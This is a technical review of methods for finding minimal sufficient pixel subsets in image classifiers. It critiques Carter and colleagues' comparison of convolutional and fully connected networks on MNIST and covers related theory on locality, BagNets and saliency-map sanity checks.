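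Here *X* and *X′* are independent random pixels from *A*, and *Y* and *Y′* are independent random pixels from *B*. The first term measures how far apart the two subsets are, and the other two subtract the spread within each. The last two terms are the subsets' mean pairwise distances multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*, because the same pixel can be drawn twice.

| Subsets compared | Dice | Hausdorff | Energy distance |
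|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 block and a copy 3 pixels to the right | 0 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 3×3 block and a copy 16 pixels to the right | 0 | 16 | 29.2 |
| 3×3 block and the grid with spacing 8, same centre | 0.11 | 9.9 | 4.4 |

The Dice coefficient is the same for the first two pairs, although one copy is right beside the original and the other is more than half the image away. The energy distance is low for the block and the grid because they have the same centre, even though their shapes are very different. If the energy distance between two networks' subsets is small, the subsets are in roughly the same part of the image, but one may still be far more scattered than the other.

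*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) warns that the Dice coefficient is poorly suited to very small structures, and finds that size affects boundary-based measures, such as the Hausdorff distance, much less. Shifting a square subset sideways by one pixel gives a Dice coefficient of 0.90 with the original if the square is 10×10, but 0.67 if it is 3×3. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) also lists complex shapes as a pitfall. A one-pixel-wide stroke shifted sideways by one pixel has a Dice coefficient of 0 with the original.

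Differences in size also limit the Dice coefficient. If one network needs 10 pixels and another needs 100 that include the same 10, the coefficient is 0.18. A low value between two architectures may therefore mean that one needs more pixels, not that they rely on different parts of the image.

The Hausdorff distance depends entirely on the most remote pixel, so one stray pixel can make it large even when two subsets overlap heavily. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends replacing the maximum with a percentile, such as the 95th, when such outliers should not matter. This helps little with tiny subsets. In a subset of nine pixels, one stray accounts for 11% of the distances, so the 95th percentile still depends on it.

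### Coherence that the method imposes

A subset may be connected because the network needs connected pixels, or because of the method used to find it. For example, a search over 16×16 patches returns solid squares of 256 pixels even for a network that relies on isolated dots.

Superpixels, which are groups of pixels that a method treats as one unit, have a weaker effect. ReX, which Kelly and colleagues use, first divides the image into four superpixels and tests which combinations keep the predicted class. It splits the superpixels in those combinations further, and repeats the process from different random partitions, 20 times by default. Each pixel's score depends on the superpixels that contained it, and neighbouring pixels usually fall in the same ones, so they tend to get similar scores and enter the subset together. ReX can separate neighbouring pixels if the partitions become fine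 enough, but it still tends to select clumps.

Other methods add a smoothness penalty or restrict the mask to smooth shapes to avoid artefacts. According to *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi found that unrestricted masks often produce artefacts. A mask can create edges that were not in the original image, and the network may treat these edges as evidence for the class. Fong and Vedaldi therefore enlarged a low-resolution mask and penalised its total variation.

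A smooth mask includes nearby details that the network does not use. Kolek and colleagues avoid this by masking shearlets, which are image components that capture edges at different scales and angles. Their explanations can keep an edge and discard the texture around it. But these explanations select shearlets rather than pixels, so their size cannot be compared with that of a pixel subset.

Sunger and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the method matters, because they applied ten methods to a single network, so its architecture cannot explain the differences in their results. The network was a convolutional classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. The top 5% of pixels formed continuous stretches of blood vessel with their own method, which penalises total variation, but were highly fragmented with a method that multiplies each pixel by its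 gradient. Their full method also gave more connected pixels than versions without the total-variation penalty or the size limit.

#### Two methods on handwritten digits

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) reports some of the smallest subsets for MNIST. For each image, the method trains a small network to produce a mask that preserves the classifier's output and internal activations. The training objective also penalises the number of pixels kept and the total variation. On a three-layer convolutional network, the masks preserve both the class and the confidence while keeping about 1–2% of the pixels (8 to 16), or roughly 5–10% of the ink in an average digit.

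Suhail and colleagues include the total-variation penalty because penalising size alone often gives "sparse, non-contiguous speckles". For MNIST, they weight size by 100 and total variation by 50. Under their formulas, nine isolated dots have a penalty of 9 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 2,700, while a solid 4×4 block has a penalty of 16 × 100 + 16 × 50 = 2,400. If both preserved the output equally well, the method would favour the 16-pixel block over the nine dots. The 1–2% figure is good evidence that a few pixels can be enough for this network, but the connectedness of those pixels is little evidence about the network because the penalty favours connected pixels.

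The same paper applies the method to several architectures, including ResNet, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but its examples cannot be used to rank them because the penalty weights vary between photographs. The size weight ranges from 5.3 to 80, and the total-variation weight from 2.7 to 57. Suhail and colleagues also show that removing the size penalty expands the mask to cover the whole object, so the choice of weights largely determines how big a subset looks.

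NICE, an older method from *Neural Image Compression and Explanation* (Li and Ji, 2019), appears to avoid the problem on MNIST. It trains a generator network to select which pixels to keep, with a penalty on their number and an optional smoothness penalty. Li and Ji set the smoothness weight to zero for MNIST because the masks already looked coherent. They used 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and for Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes.

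However, the generator is itself convolutional. On MNIST, it is a single 3×3 filter, so whether it keeps a pixel depends only on that pixel and its eight immediate neighbours. Two adjacent pixels share six of their nine inputs, so they will often get similar values. Such a simple filter mostly follows the digit's strokes, which are already connected in the original image. For Caltech256, the generator shrinks its map eightfold in each direction and then enlarges it again, which makes it much like a patch grid. A method without a smoothness penalty can therefore still favour some shapes over others.

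Carter and colleagues' search removes pixels one at a time, with no generator and no smoothness penalty. This makes it much better suited to measuring coherence, although ties can still introduce a bias. Suppose the earlier classifier, which needs any 10 of 20 white pixels, is given an image where those 20 pixels form a vertical stroke. If the search breaks ties by removing the first pixel in reading order, it removes the top half of the stroke and returns the bottom half as one connected piece. Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties may not be, and very small differences then determine the shape of the returned set.

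### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers can attribute a difference in subsets to architecture only if they keep the rest of the procedure the same. Both networks should classify every image correctly and meet the same confidence threshold, because including one network's mistakes would mix the effects of accuracy and architecture. Kelly and colleagues use the same images for every model and adjust for whether each classification was correct. The networks should also have similar overall accuracy.

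The baseline must be the same colour for every network, not just the same number after preprocessing. If input resolutions differ, sizes and distances both need a common scale, such as a fraction of the image width. For verified subsets, the range ε and the verifier's time limit should be the same for every network.

Holding the search fixed is harder. Kelly and colleagues use the same settings and random seed for every network, so ReX starts from the same superpixels each time, but its later divisions depend on how each network responds. The sensitivity maps of Wu and colleagues also give each network its own testing order. Using the same order for both networks may suit one better than the other. Neither choice is neutral, so a sensible check is to repeat the comparison with several orders, or with two searches that favour different shapes. If a difference between architectures persists,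 it is much more likely to come from the networks.

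## Convolutional and fully connected networks on handwritten digits

On handwritten digits, the comparison by Carter and colleagues comes closest to these conditions. They ran the same search, with the same baseline and threshold, on a convolutional network and an MLP of nearly equal accuracy. They called the resulting minimal masked subsets sufficient input subsets (SIS). The convolutional network's subsets were mostly connected pieces of stroke, while the MLP's were scattered across the digit.

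### Ranking the pixels and rebuilding the image

The search applies only to images whose class gets a probability of at least 0.7. For each one, it looks for a collection of non-overlapping subsets that meets three conditions:

1. Each subset alone keeps the probability at 0.7 or higher.
2. No smaller set inside any of the subsets does so.
3. After masking the whole collection, the rest of the image no longer reaches 0.7.

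The procedure guarantees the first and third conditions. It guarantees the second only for the removal of single pixels.

Masking replaces each pixel with its average over the dataset, so a fully masked digit is a grey smudge, brightest near the middle and black at the corners. Carter and colleagues support using averages with measurements on beer reviews, not digits. If the average image scores 0.7 or higher for some class, the search returns no subsets for that class.

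The first of three procedures, BackSelect, ranks the pixels. It tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose removal leaves the probability highest and places it on top of a stack. It repeats this until no pixels remain. The pixels that the prediction depends on least end up at the bottom of the stack.

FindSIS then starts from the fully masked image, restores pixels one at a time from the top of the stack, and stops as soon as the probability reaches 0.7. SIScollection masks the subset FindSIS found. If the probability is still at least 0.7, it runs the other two procedures again on the remaining pixels.

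A four-pixel image can illustrate the whole search. Pixels *a* and *b* form the left stroke of a 4, and *c* and *d* form the right stroke. The left stroke scores 0.9 when complete, and the right stroke scores 0.8. Either stroke scores 0.3 with only one of its pixels and 0.1 with none. The probability of "4" is the higher of the two scores.

| Step | Pixels kept | Probability after masking each one | Pixel masked |
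|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a, b, c, d* | *a* 0.8, *b* 0.8, *c* 0.9, *d* 0.9 | *c* |
| 2 | *a, b, d* | *a* 0.3, *b* 0.3, *d* 0.9 | *d* |
| 3 | *a, b* | *a* 0.3, *b* 0.3 | *a* |
| 4 | *b* | *b* 0.1 | *b* |

FindSIS restores *b*, which gives 0.3, and then *a*, which gives 0.9, so the first subset is {*a*, *b*}. With those two masked, *c* and *d* still give 0.8, and a second sweep returns {*c*, *d*}. Nothing is left, so the search ends, having found both strokes.

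The guarantee for single pixels follows from how BackSelect chooses which pixel to mask. Suppose FindSIS returns a set *S*. When only the pixels in *S* remained unmasked, BackSelect next masked the one whose removal lowered the probability least, and the probability still fell below 0.7. Masking any other pixel in *S* would have lowered it at least as much.

A search could instead start from the masked image and repeatedly add the pixel that raises the probability most. Carter and colleagues searched backward because this tests each pixel while the others are still present, which makes it better at detecting pixels that affect the prediction only in combination. If a long stroke raised the probability only when complete, adding its first few pixels would have no effect, and a forward search might collect parts of several strokes before finishing one.

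### The cost of one sweep

The first step of BackSelect tries 784 maskings of an MNIST image, the second 783, and so on down to one:

$$784 + 783 + \dots + 1 = \frac{784 \times 785}{2} = 307{,}720$$

Each masking requires one evaluation of the network. The maskings within a step do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can evaluate them as a batch. A sweep then takes 784 batches, run one after another.

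FindSIS adds very little computation, because it rebuilds sets that BackSelect has already passed through. The implementation of the search in the software package seqgra stores the probability of every set along the way. Later sweeps need slightly fewer evaluations because they skip the pixels already in a subset. After a first subset of 20 pixels, for example, the second sweep needs 292,230.

Almost all of the 10,000 test images reach the threshold, so one sweep per image takes about three billion evaluations per network, which is feasible for networks this small. A single sweep of a 224×224 photograph would take about 1.26 billion evaluations. For this reason, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses a faster variant on ImageNet, which ranks pixels by their gradients and masks many at once.

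One sweep also determines the first subset for every threshold. If the threshold is raised from 0.7 to 0.9, FindSIS restores the same pixels first and may then restore more from the same stack, so the subset grows or stays the same. Carter and colleagues used only 0.7 for digits, but they could have plotted subset size against threshold for both networks without further sweeps. The plot would have shown whether the contrast between the networks depends on the threshold.

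### Why the sweep must not stop early

Stopping BackSelect as soon as the probability drops below 0.7 can return a larger set than necessary. Carter and colleagues show this with an image of a 9. As BackSelect masks more of the image, the convolutional network's probability for "9" falls below 0.7, climbs back above it, and later falls for good. Stopping at the first fall would have returned a set with a probability of 0.700. The full sweep returns a much smaller set, with a probability of 0.704, that looks more like a recognisable part of a 9.

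The larger set passes the single-pixel test but contains the smaller one, so it is not minimal. The recovery probably happens because, with part of the 9 gone, some of the remaining pixels fit another digit better, and masking them favors "9" again.

Stopping early would save almost no time, because the last steps have few pixels left to try. If the probability first fell with 100 pixels left, the rest of the sweep would take 5,050 evaluations, or 1.6% of the total. Stopping early could also distort a comparison between architectures. If one network's probability dipped and recovered more often than the other's, early stopping would inflate that network's subsets more.

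### Checks on what the search finds

The search doesn't favour connected subsets, but it could still miss a connected pattern that a network uses. In the paper's best check of this, Carter and colleagues applied the search to convolutional networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists know the short sequences, called motifs, that many of these proteins recognise. Across 422 datasets, the subsets found by the search matched the known motifs more closely than those from the alternative methods. The search's subsets were typically short runs of neighbouring DNA letters, as the biology would suggest.

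For digits there is no known answer to compare the subsets with, but one experiment gives some evidence that the search finds pixels that affect the network's decision. Carter and colleagues made small changes to an image of a 9 so that the convolutional network confidently classified it as a 4, though it still looked like a 9. It's hard to see what changed in the full image, but the subsets reveal it because they contain patterns similar to those the network uses for ordinary 4s.

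Ties are a weakness because seqgra masks the first of several tied pixels, so it tends to keep those near the bottom of the image. In their 2020 study, Carter and colleagues found that the pixels kept for one network, ResNet20, were concentrated along the bottom border of CIFAR-10 images, and traced this to tie-breaking. Exact ties probably arise when the network is so confident that the computer rounds many slightly different probabilities to the same number. The same problem could easily occur early in a sweep over a clear digit, and it could affect two networks to different degrees.

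### The two networks

The convolutional network follows an example distributed with Keras, a software library for neural networks. The MLP has two hidden layers of equal width.

| Convolutional network | Weights | MLP | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 filters, 3×3 | 288 | 250 units | 196,000 |
| 64 filters, 3×3 | 18,432 | 250 units | 62,500 |
| 2×2 max pooling | 0 | | |
| 128 fully connected units | 1,179,648 | | |
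| 10 output units, softmax | 1,280 | 10 output units, softmax | 2,500 |

Carter and colleagues trained both networks on the same 60,000 images with the same optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Both networks reached 99.7% accuracy on the training images. The convolutional network did slightly better on the test images, with 99.1% accuracy (about 90 errors) against 98.3% (about 170 errors) for the fully connected network.

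Both networks were trained with dropout, but at different rates. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. The convolutional network had a dropout rate of 25% after pooling and 50% after its 128-unit layer, while the MLP had 20% after each hidden layer. This difference matters because dropout might well influence how a network copes with missing information, and therefore what its subsets look like. The 2020 study found that dropping random *input* pixels during training reduced but did not eliminate convolutional networks' reliance on a few meaningless pixels. Dropping input pixels is different from dropping units inside the network, but the finding makes the mismatch in rates harder to dismiss.

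### Clustering the subsets for the digit 4

Carter and colleagues collected the subsets from every test image that either network confidently classified as a 4, and grouped them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that requires only a distance between each pair of items. They used the energy distance between pixel locations. DBSCAN links subsets that lie close together in well-populated regions, and each chain of links becomes a cluster. It doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it leaves isolated subsets unassigned.

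Clustering the convolutional network's subsets alone had produced eight clusters for the digit 4, each showing a different pattern, so a single network can evidently recognise a 4 in several ways. One pattern consisted of parallel slanted lines, which according to Carter and colleagues never occur in other digits.

When Carter and colleagues clustered the pixel subsets from both networks together, most clusters contained subsets from only one network. The convolutional network's subsets were mainly connected strokes covering a small portion of the digit. The fully connected network's subsets had pixels throughout the digit, which the researchers took to mean that this network relies more on the overall shape of the handwriting.

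The clusters show that the subsets are distributed differently over the image, but not that the networks use unrelated evidence. Two subsets can be far apart in energy distance even if one contains the other. Suppose one network's minimal subset is the top five pixels of a vertical line 20 pixels long, and another's is the whole line. The energy distance between them is 7.55, more than twice the distance between a 3×3 block and a copy of it three pixels away. DBSCAN could put these subsets in different clusters even though both networks use the top of the line.

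The difference in shape is more informative, but the evidence for it is visual. Carter and colleagues did not report the average number of pixels, the distance between them or the number of connected pieces for either network. Their study is evidence that the two networks' pixel sets differ in spread and coherence on digits, but it does not show which network needs more pixels.

Scattered subsets also need not mean that the MLP uses a digit's overall shape. Carter and colleagues prove that, for a model that adds up a separate contribution from each pixel, the search returns the pixels with the largest contributions, wherever they are. Such a model cannot detect shape because it ignores how pixels combine, yet its subsets could still be scattered across the digit. An MLP with two hidden layers can do more than add up pixel contributions, but scattered subsets alone do not show that it does.

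### One network's subsets tested on the other

Carter and colleagues also tested each network on the subsets found with the other. For images confidently classified as 4, they masked everything outside the subset and recorded the probability that the other network assigned to "4". Subsets from either network were typically insufficient for the other to make the same decision. They concluded that the two networks base their decisions on different evidence.

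Part of this failure arises because FindSIS stops as soon as the probability passes 0.7, so a subset often has almost no margin, as with the 9 that ended at 0.704. Another network could respond to the same stroke and still fall short with a probability of 0.65. The distribution of probabilities is more informative than the pass rate because it separates near misses like this from probabilities near zero.

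A bigger problem is that there is no control, which would be a second convolutional network trained the same way from a different random start. If pixel subsets fail to transfer even between two such networks, their failure to transfer between a convolutional network and an MLP is little evidence that architecture matters.

Carter and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10 in their 2020 study. They kept the 5% of pixels ranked highest for one ResNet18, a convolutional network, and measured several networks' accuracy on the resulting images.

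| Network tested on the subsets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 that produced them | 94.8% |
| Another ResNet18, trained separately | 25.8% |
| ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| VGG16 | 27.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. The second ResNet18 did slightly worse than the two networks with different architectures, so sharing an architecture gave no advantage. The test counted only the top class, so narrowly missing a threshold cannot explain these numbers. Two convolutional networks might agree more closely on digits, which are simpler than photographs. But without the same control on MNIST, the failure to transfer is weak evidence of an architectural difference.

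Minimal sufficient sets can also transfer poorly between sound classifiers. In *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) searched for minimal sets of sound frequencies that preserve a classifier's decision, then tested them on other classifiers for the same task. For music genres, the sets transferred about 26% of the time. In some tasks, they found classifiers that had similar sizes, architectures and performance to the others, but sets did not transfer between them in either direction. Kelly and Chockler only suppose that transfer between image classifiers is poor and know of no study of it, but the tests on digits and CIFAR-10 had already measured it.

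### Whether the convolutional network would confuse other characters

Carter and colleagues infer from the joint clusters that the convolutional network is more likely than the MLP to misclassify other handwritten characters as a 4 if they share some of a 4's strokes. If a short stroke on an average grey background is enough for the network to classify an image as a 4, a letter or symbol containing that stroke might be enough too.

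They did not test this on other characters, and real letters differ greatly from masked digits. A letter has a black background and other strokes, which can count against "4". Masked sufficiency is not monotone, so the stroke could be sufficient when the other pixels are grey but not when it is part of a letter. The MLP isn't obviously safer, either. A subset of 15 scattered pixels doesn't constrain the other 769, so many drawings that look nothing like a 4 could match those 15.

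The inference about how the networks generalise is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has not been tested directly. An easy test would be to give both networks a set of handwritten letters and count how many each classifies as a 4 with a probability of at least 0.7. On real digits, the convolutional network made fewer mistakes, so any reliance on partial strokes did not visibly hurt its accuracy.

### A similar contrast in text

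The same paper also compares architectures on beer reviews. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network and an LSTM to predict the aroma rating. An LSTM processes words in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. The two networks had almost equal errors on the test reviews.

The convolutional network's subsets were often single words or short phrases of general praise, and every subset in the clusters for "delicious", "very nice" and "wow" came from it. The LSTM's subsets were more often combinations of words about aroma, and they made up 70% of the cluster around "complex aroma". As with the digits, the convolutional network relied on small local pieces of the input.

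But the two networks' subsets overlapped much more on reviews than on digits, and 10 of the 13 clusters for positive reviews contained subsets from both. The convolutional network was also more restrictive than the one for digits. Its filters were three words wide, and the next layer kept only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the review, so a preference for short phrases is unsurprising. The text result is therefore a weak guide to the digit network, which has a large fully connected layer after its filters.

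### Repeating the comparison

The digit study is limited mainly by having only one network of each kind. Carter and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that training from another random start can produce a substantially different network, and there they trained five networks for each of three architectures. Joint clustering also covers only the digit 4. For the MLP, the 2019 paper adds separate clusters for 4 and 7 and a few randomly chosen examples of each, which is too little to tell whether the pattern holds for a round digit such as 0 or a single stroke such as 1.

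A better experiment would use several separately trained networks of each kind to test whether subsets differ more between architectures than within them. For each subset, it would also report the number of pixels, the mean distance between them and the share in the largest connected piece. Carter, Mueller and colleagues have published code that includes material for MNIST, and the experiment would need little computation by current standards, but no replication of this kind seems to have appeared.

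The later direct comparisons on digits use subsets verified to be sufficient. Wu and colleagues (2022) remark that subsets for convolutional networks tend to be less scattered than those for fully connected ones, and attribute this to the convolutions. This agrees with the 2019 result, although it too is a judgement from example pictures. The comparison is also uneven, because the fully connected network had an accuracy of only 92.26%, while the convolutional one had a state-of-the-art design that was too large for exact verification. Wu and colleagues therefore used a faster verifier for the convolutional network. It leaves some pixels undecided, and these stay in the subset. The extra pixels could make a subset look more scattered, or fill its gaps and make it look more connected.

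Wu and colleagues also trained several more complex networks on MNIST and found that the pixel subsets for every network extended further into the background than those for other datasets. Some of the scatter seems to come from the digits themselves, since identifying a digit may depend on certain places containing no ink.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports verified subsets averaging 101 pixels for a convolutional network and 179 for a fully connected one, when every other pixel may change by up to 5% of the brightness range. The averages cover the first 100 test images, excluding those where no such change could alter the decision. No one has measured whether the convolutional network also has smaller masked subsets.

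## Why convolution can favour local subsets

The convolutional network's subsets for digits were mostly connected strokes, while the MLP's were scattered. Convolutional filters read small patches, which may help explain the difference but does not guarantee compact subsets. Compactness also depends on how the later layers combine the filters' responses, and a few simple functions show how much this matters.

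### Templates, maxima and minima

Carter and colleagues work out what their search returns for several simple classifiers. One is a template, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$. If $z_i$ is the baseline value of pixel *i*, masking everything outside a subset *S* gives a score of:

$$\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i (x_i - z_i)$$

The first two terms add up to the score of the fully masked image. Each pixel in *S* adds a contribution that doesn't depend on the other pixels in *S*. The search therefore removes the pixels with the smallest contributions first and keeps those with the largest, wherever they lie in the image.

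Now suppose the classifier takes the largest response from a set of local detectors, each of which reads only a small patch $P_k$:

$$f(x) = \max_k g_k(x_{P_k})$$

Every minimal subset then lies inside a single patch. If a subset is sufficient, at least one detector reaches the threshold. Pixels outside that detector's patch cannot affect its response, so removing them leaves the subset sufficient.

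With a minimum over the detectors instead of a maximum, every detector has to reach the threshold, so the subset must contain enough pixels for all of them. Carter and colleagues prove this for detectors that read separate groups of pixels and need every pixel in their group. The search returns all the groups together as one subset for a minimum, but returns each group separately for a maximum.

For a vertical line of 12 white pixels on a black background, with a black baseline, the minimal subsets depend on how the classifier combines pixels. If each white pixel adds 1 to a template score and the threshold is 8, any 8 of the 12 form a minimal subset. Only five of these 495 subsets are unbroken. A maximum over 3×3 detectors that count white pixels, with a threshold of 3, needs only three neighbouring pixels. A minimum over two of these detectors, one at each end of the line, needs six pixels,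 three at the top and three at the bottom.

Adding up local responses can also favour neighbouring pixels. Suppose a filter three pixels tall and one pixel wide adds up the pixels beneath it, subtracts 2, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 1 where all three pixels are white and 0 everywhere else, so its outputs along the full line add up to 10. Masking an end pixel lowers this total by 1, while masking one near the middle lowers it by 3. The search therefore trims the line from its ends, and with a threshold of 4 it returns six neighbouring pixels.

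| Rule | Pixels in subset | Connected pieces | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, averaged over all 495 subsets | 8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Maximum over detectors | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Minimum over two detectors | 6 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Sum of filter responses | 6 | 1 | 2.3 |

The preference for neighbours in the last row depends on the cut-off at zero. Without it, each white pixel would add 3 to the total, and the classifier would be a template again. Convolution alone therefore doesn't favour neighbouring pixels, but local filters followed by a nonlinearity can. The digit network of Carter and colleagues has both.

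Local detectors can also lead to scattered subsets. A network that needed three pixels from each of four separate strokes would have a 12-pixel subset in four pieces, larger than the template's eight pixels. Real networks also have to choose between classes. Three pixels from a vertical line fit a 1 as well as a 4, so a subset for "4" probably has to include pixels that make the other digits less likely.

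Carter and colleagues also analyse a classifier that compares a fixed set of pixels with a stored pattern. If the threshold equals the original image's score, the sufficient subset contains every compared pixel whose original value is closer to the pattern than its baseline value. A pattern that covers a whole digit can therefore give a subset spread across the digit.

### Shuffling the pixels

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, a fully connected network (MLP) under standard training learns the shuffled problem exactly as it would learn the original.

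The first layer multiplies the image *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. If *P* is the shuffle, then:

$$Wx = (WP^{-1})(Px)$$

Rearranging the first-layer weights to match the shuffle therefore gives a network whose output for the shuffled image is the same as the original network's output for *x*. Standard initialisation draws these weights independently from one distribution, so the rearranged starting weights are just as likely as the original ones. Each training step changes the weight for a given pixel by the same amount in both networks, wherever the pixel has moved, so the networks still match at the end of training.

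The proof covers networks of any depth and common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, Adam and AdaGrad. Carter and colleagues trained their MLP with Adadelta, which Li and colleagues do not list. But it also applies the same rule to each weight separately, so the argument should hold for that MLP.

It also applies to sufficient subsets, because the average baseline moves with the pixels and the search uses only the network's outputs. If a researcher shuffled the images, trained an MLP, found its subsets and moved their pixels back to their original positions, the subsets would be the same as without the shuffle, apart from ties and the usual variation between training runs.

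If the search ignores pixel positions, any coherence in an MLP's subsets must therefore come from the data. Digit images could well produce some, since neighbouring pixels often have similar values and ink forms connected strokes. An MLP's subsets may therefore be connected even though its architecture does not favour connected subsets.

The filters in a convolutional network always combine neighbouring positions, so the network cannot compensate for shuffled pixels by rearranging its filter weights. For example, rearranging the nine weights of a 3×3 filter cannot bring together pixels that the shuffle has moved to opposite corners of the image.

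Li and colleagues also describe a task in which this difference affects learning. Each image is a row of *d* pixels with two white ones, and the network must learn whether the two are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any method that treats all shuffles alike needs at least *d*/10 training examples to reduce its expected error to 25%, or 79 examples for a row of 784 pixels. With nine examples, a two-layer convolutional network that fits its training data has a 99% chance of learning the task perfectly, however long the row is.

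The lower bound holds because a small training set leaves many pixels black in every example. As a result, some shuffle of the pixels will often leave all the training images unchanged but turn a new adjacent pair into a pair with a gap. A method that treats all pixel orderings alike cannot distinguish the two pairs.

The paper's main result shows a much larger gap, in which the convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples while the other network needs a number that grows with *d*². The convolutional network in that proof has filters only one pixel wide, so its advantage comes from weight sharing and is not evidence about locality. The adjacent-pixel task is more relevant to subsets, although learning from fewer examples is different from relying on fewer pixels.

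### Distant parts and local weights

A convolutional network can require evidence from several distant places. *Why do CNNs excel at feature extraction?* (Nandakumar, Tagade and Liu, 2023) defines a class of pictures by a list of features that must all be present. For example, a face must contain a mouth, ears, eyes and a nose. Each feature can appear anywhere and match any of several small stored images. In effect, the classifier takes a maximum over positions and stored images, then a minimum over features.

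Nandakumar and colleagues prove that a network with one convolutional layer, followed by fully connected layers, can classify such pictures without error. A minimal subset for that network would need pixels from every feature, however far apart they were. The proof uses weights chosen for the purpose, but Nandakumar and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on pictures built from pieces of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing images). The trained networks came close to perfect accuracy when they had enough data.

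The digit network of Carter and colleagues also ends in fully connected layers, so the connected strokes in its sufficient pixel sets result from training rather than from a limit of its architecture.

Fully connected networks can also learn local weights. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one with 100 hidden units to distinguish two classes of synthetic 28×28 images. Brightness varied over shorter distances in one class than in the other. The network reached more than 98% accuracy, and about half of its hidden units each developed large weights in only one small region of the image.

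In a control experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt used images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but without the sharp edges. None of the units became local. The architecture was the same in both experiments, so the difference came from the data, as follows from the permutation argument.

They measure localisation with the inverse participation ratio of a unit's weights:

$$\text{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

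If nine weights are equal and all others are zero, the ratio is 1/9 whether the nine form a 3×3 block or are scattered over the image. The ratio therefore shows that a unit depends on few pixels, but not that those pixels are close together. The evidence that they are close together comes from pictures of the weights.

Ordinary training on real images may produce less of this structure. According to Ingrosso and Goldt, fully connected networks in earlier work developed it only with specially designed penalties. *Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021) reports that repeatedly deleting a fully connected network's smallest weights also leaves units that take input from small local patches, and that these patches become more local as the deletion continues. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) explains mathematically how patterns beyond pairwise correlations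 drive a unit towards local weights during training.

These studies examine weights, not sufficient subsets. Local weights in the first layer make local sufficient subsets more plausible for an MLP, but later layers can still combine responses from across the image.

### BagNets

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, convolutional networks that can use only local evidence. A BagNet is a ResNet50 modified so that each unit in its last convolutional layer receives input from a patch of at most 33×33 pixels, about 2% of a 224×224 photograph. The network computes class scores for each patch and averages them over the image, regardless of where the patches are.

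The network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17×17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Local evidence is therefore enough to classify most of these photographs at least approximately.

A BagNet averages the scores of its patches, so one patch is not necessarily enough. Brendel and Bethge also replaced each patch's score with 1 if it was above a cut-off and 0 if it was not. With some cut-offs, top-five accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original. The number of patches that favour a class evidently carries most of the information. A sufficient subset for a BagNet could therefore consist of many small fragments from different parts of the photograph.

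The rule for sufficiency would also matter. One distinctive fragment in an otherwise blank image might make its class the top prediction, but the class's probability could remain low because averaging dilutes the fragment's score.

Brendel and Bethge then tested whether ordinary convolutional networks also add up separate pieces of evidence. They masked patches of a photograph one at a time and all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In the 16-layer VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Distant parts interacted more strongly in deeper and more accurate networks.

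So even in 2019, the better networks fitted the BagNet description less well. ConvNeXt and vision transformers came later. In deep networks, normalisation and the receptive field may also affect how widely the evidence is spread.

### Saliency maps from untrained networks

A convolutional network can produce coherent-looking explanations before it has learned anything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, demonstrated this with a network that has a single 3×3 filter with random weights $w_{kl}$. The network sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of its output at pixel (*i*, *j*) is:

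$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{-1 \le k,\,l \le 1} w_{kl}\, a_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

Here *a* is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. In a uniform region of the image, all nine values of *a* are the same, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some responses are positive and others negative, which changes the gradient. The gradient map therefore looks like an outline of the object, even though the weights are random. For a linear model with random weights, the map is white noise.

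Adebayo and colleagues also replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. Plain gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, hardly changed even when all the weights were random, so they contained almost no information about what the network had learned.

Another test used networks trained on MNIST with randomly assigned labels. Maps made by multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value still showed the shape of the digit, partly because black pixels have a value of zero. Subsets found with a black baseline are similarly biased towards the digit's strokes.

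These checks became a standard test for saliency methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats them as a minimum requirement for any explanation method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a transformer designed to be interpretable. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the original study fully passed.

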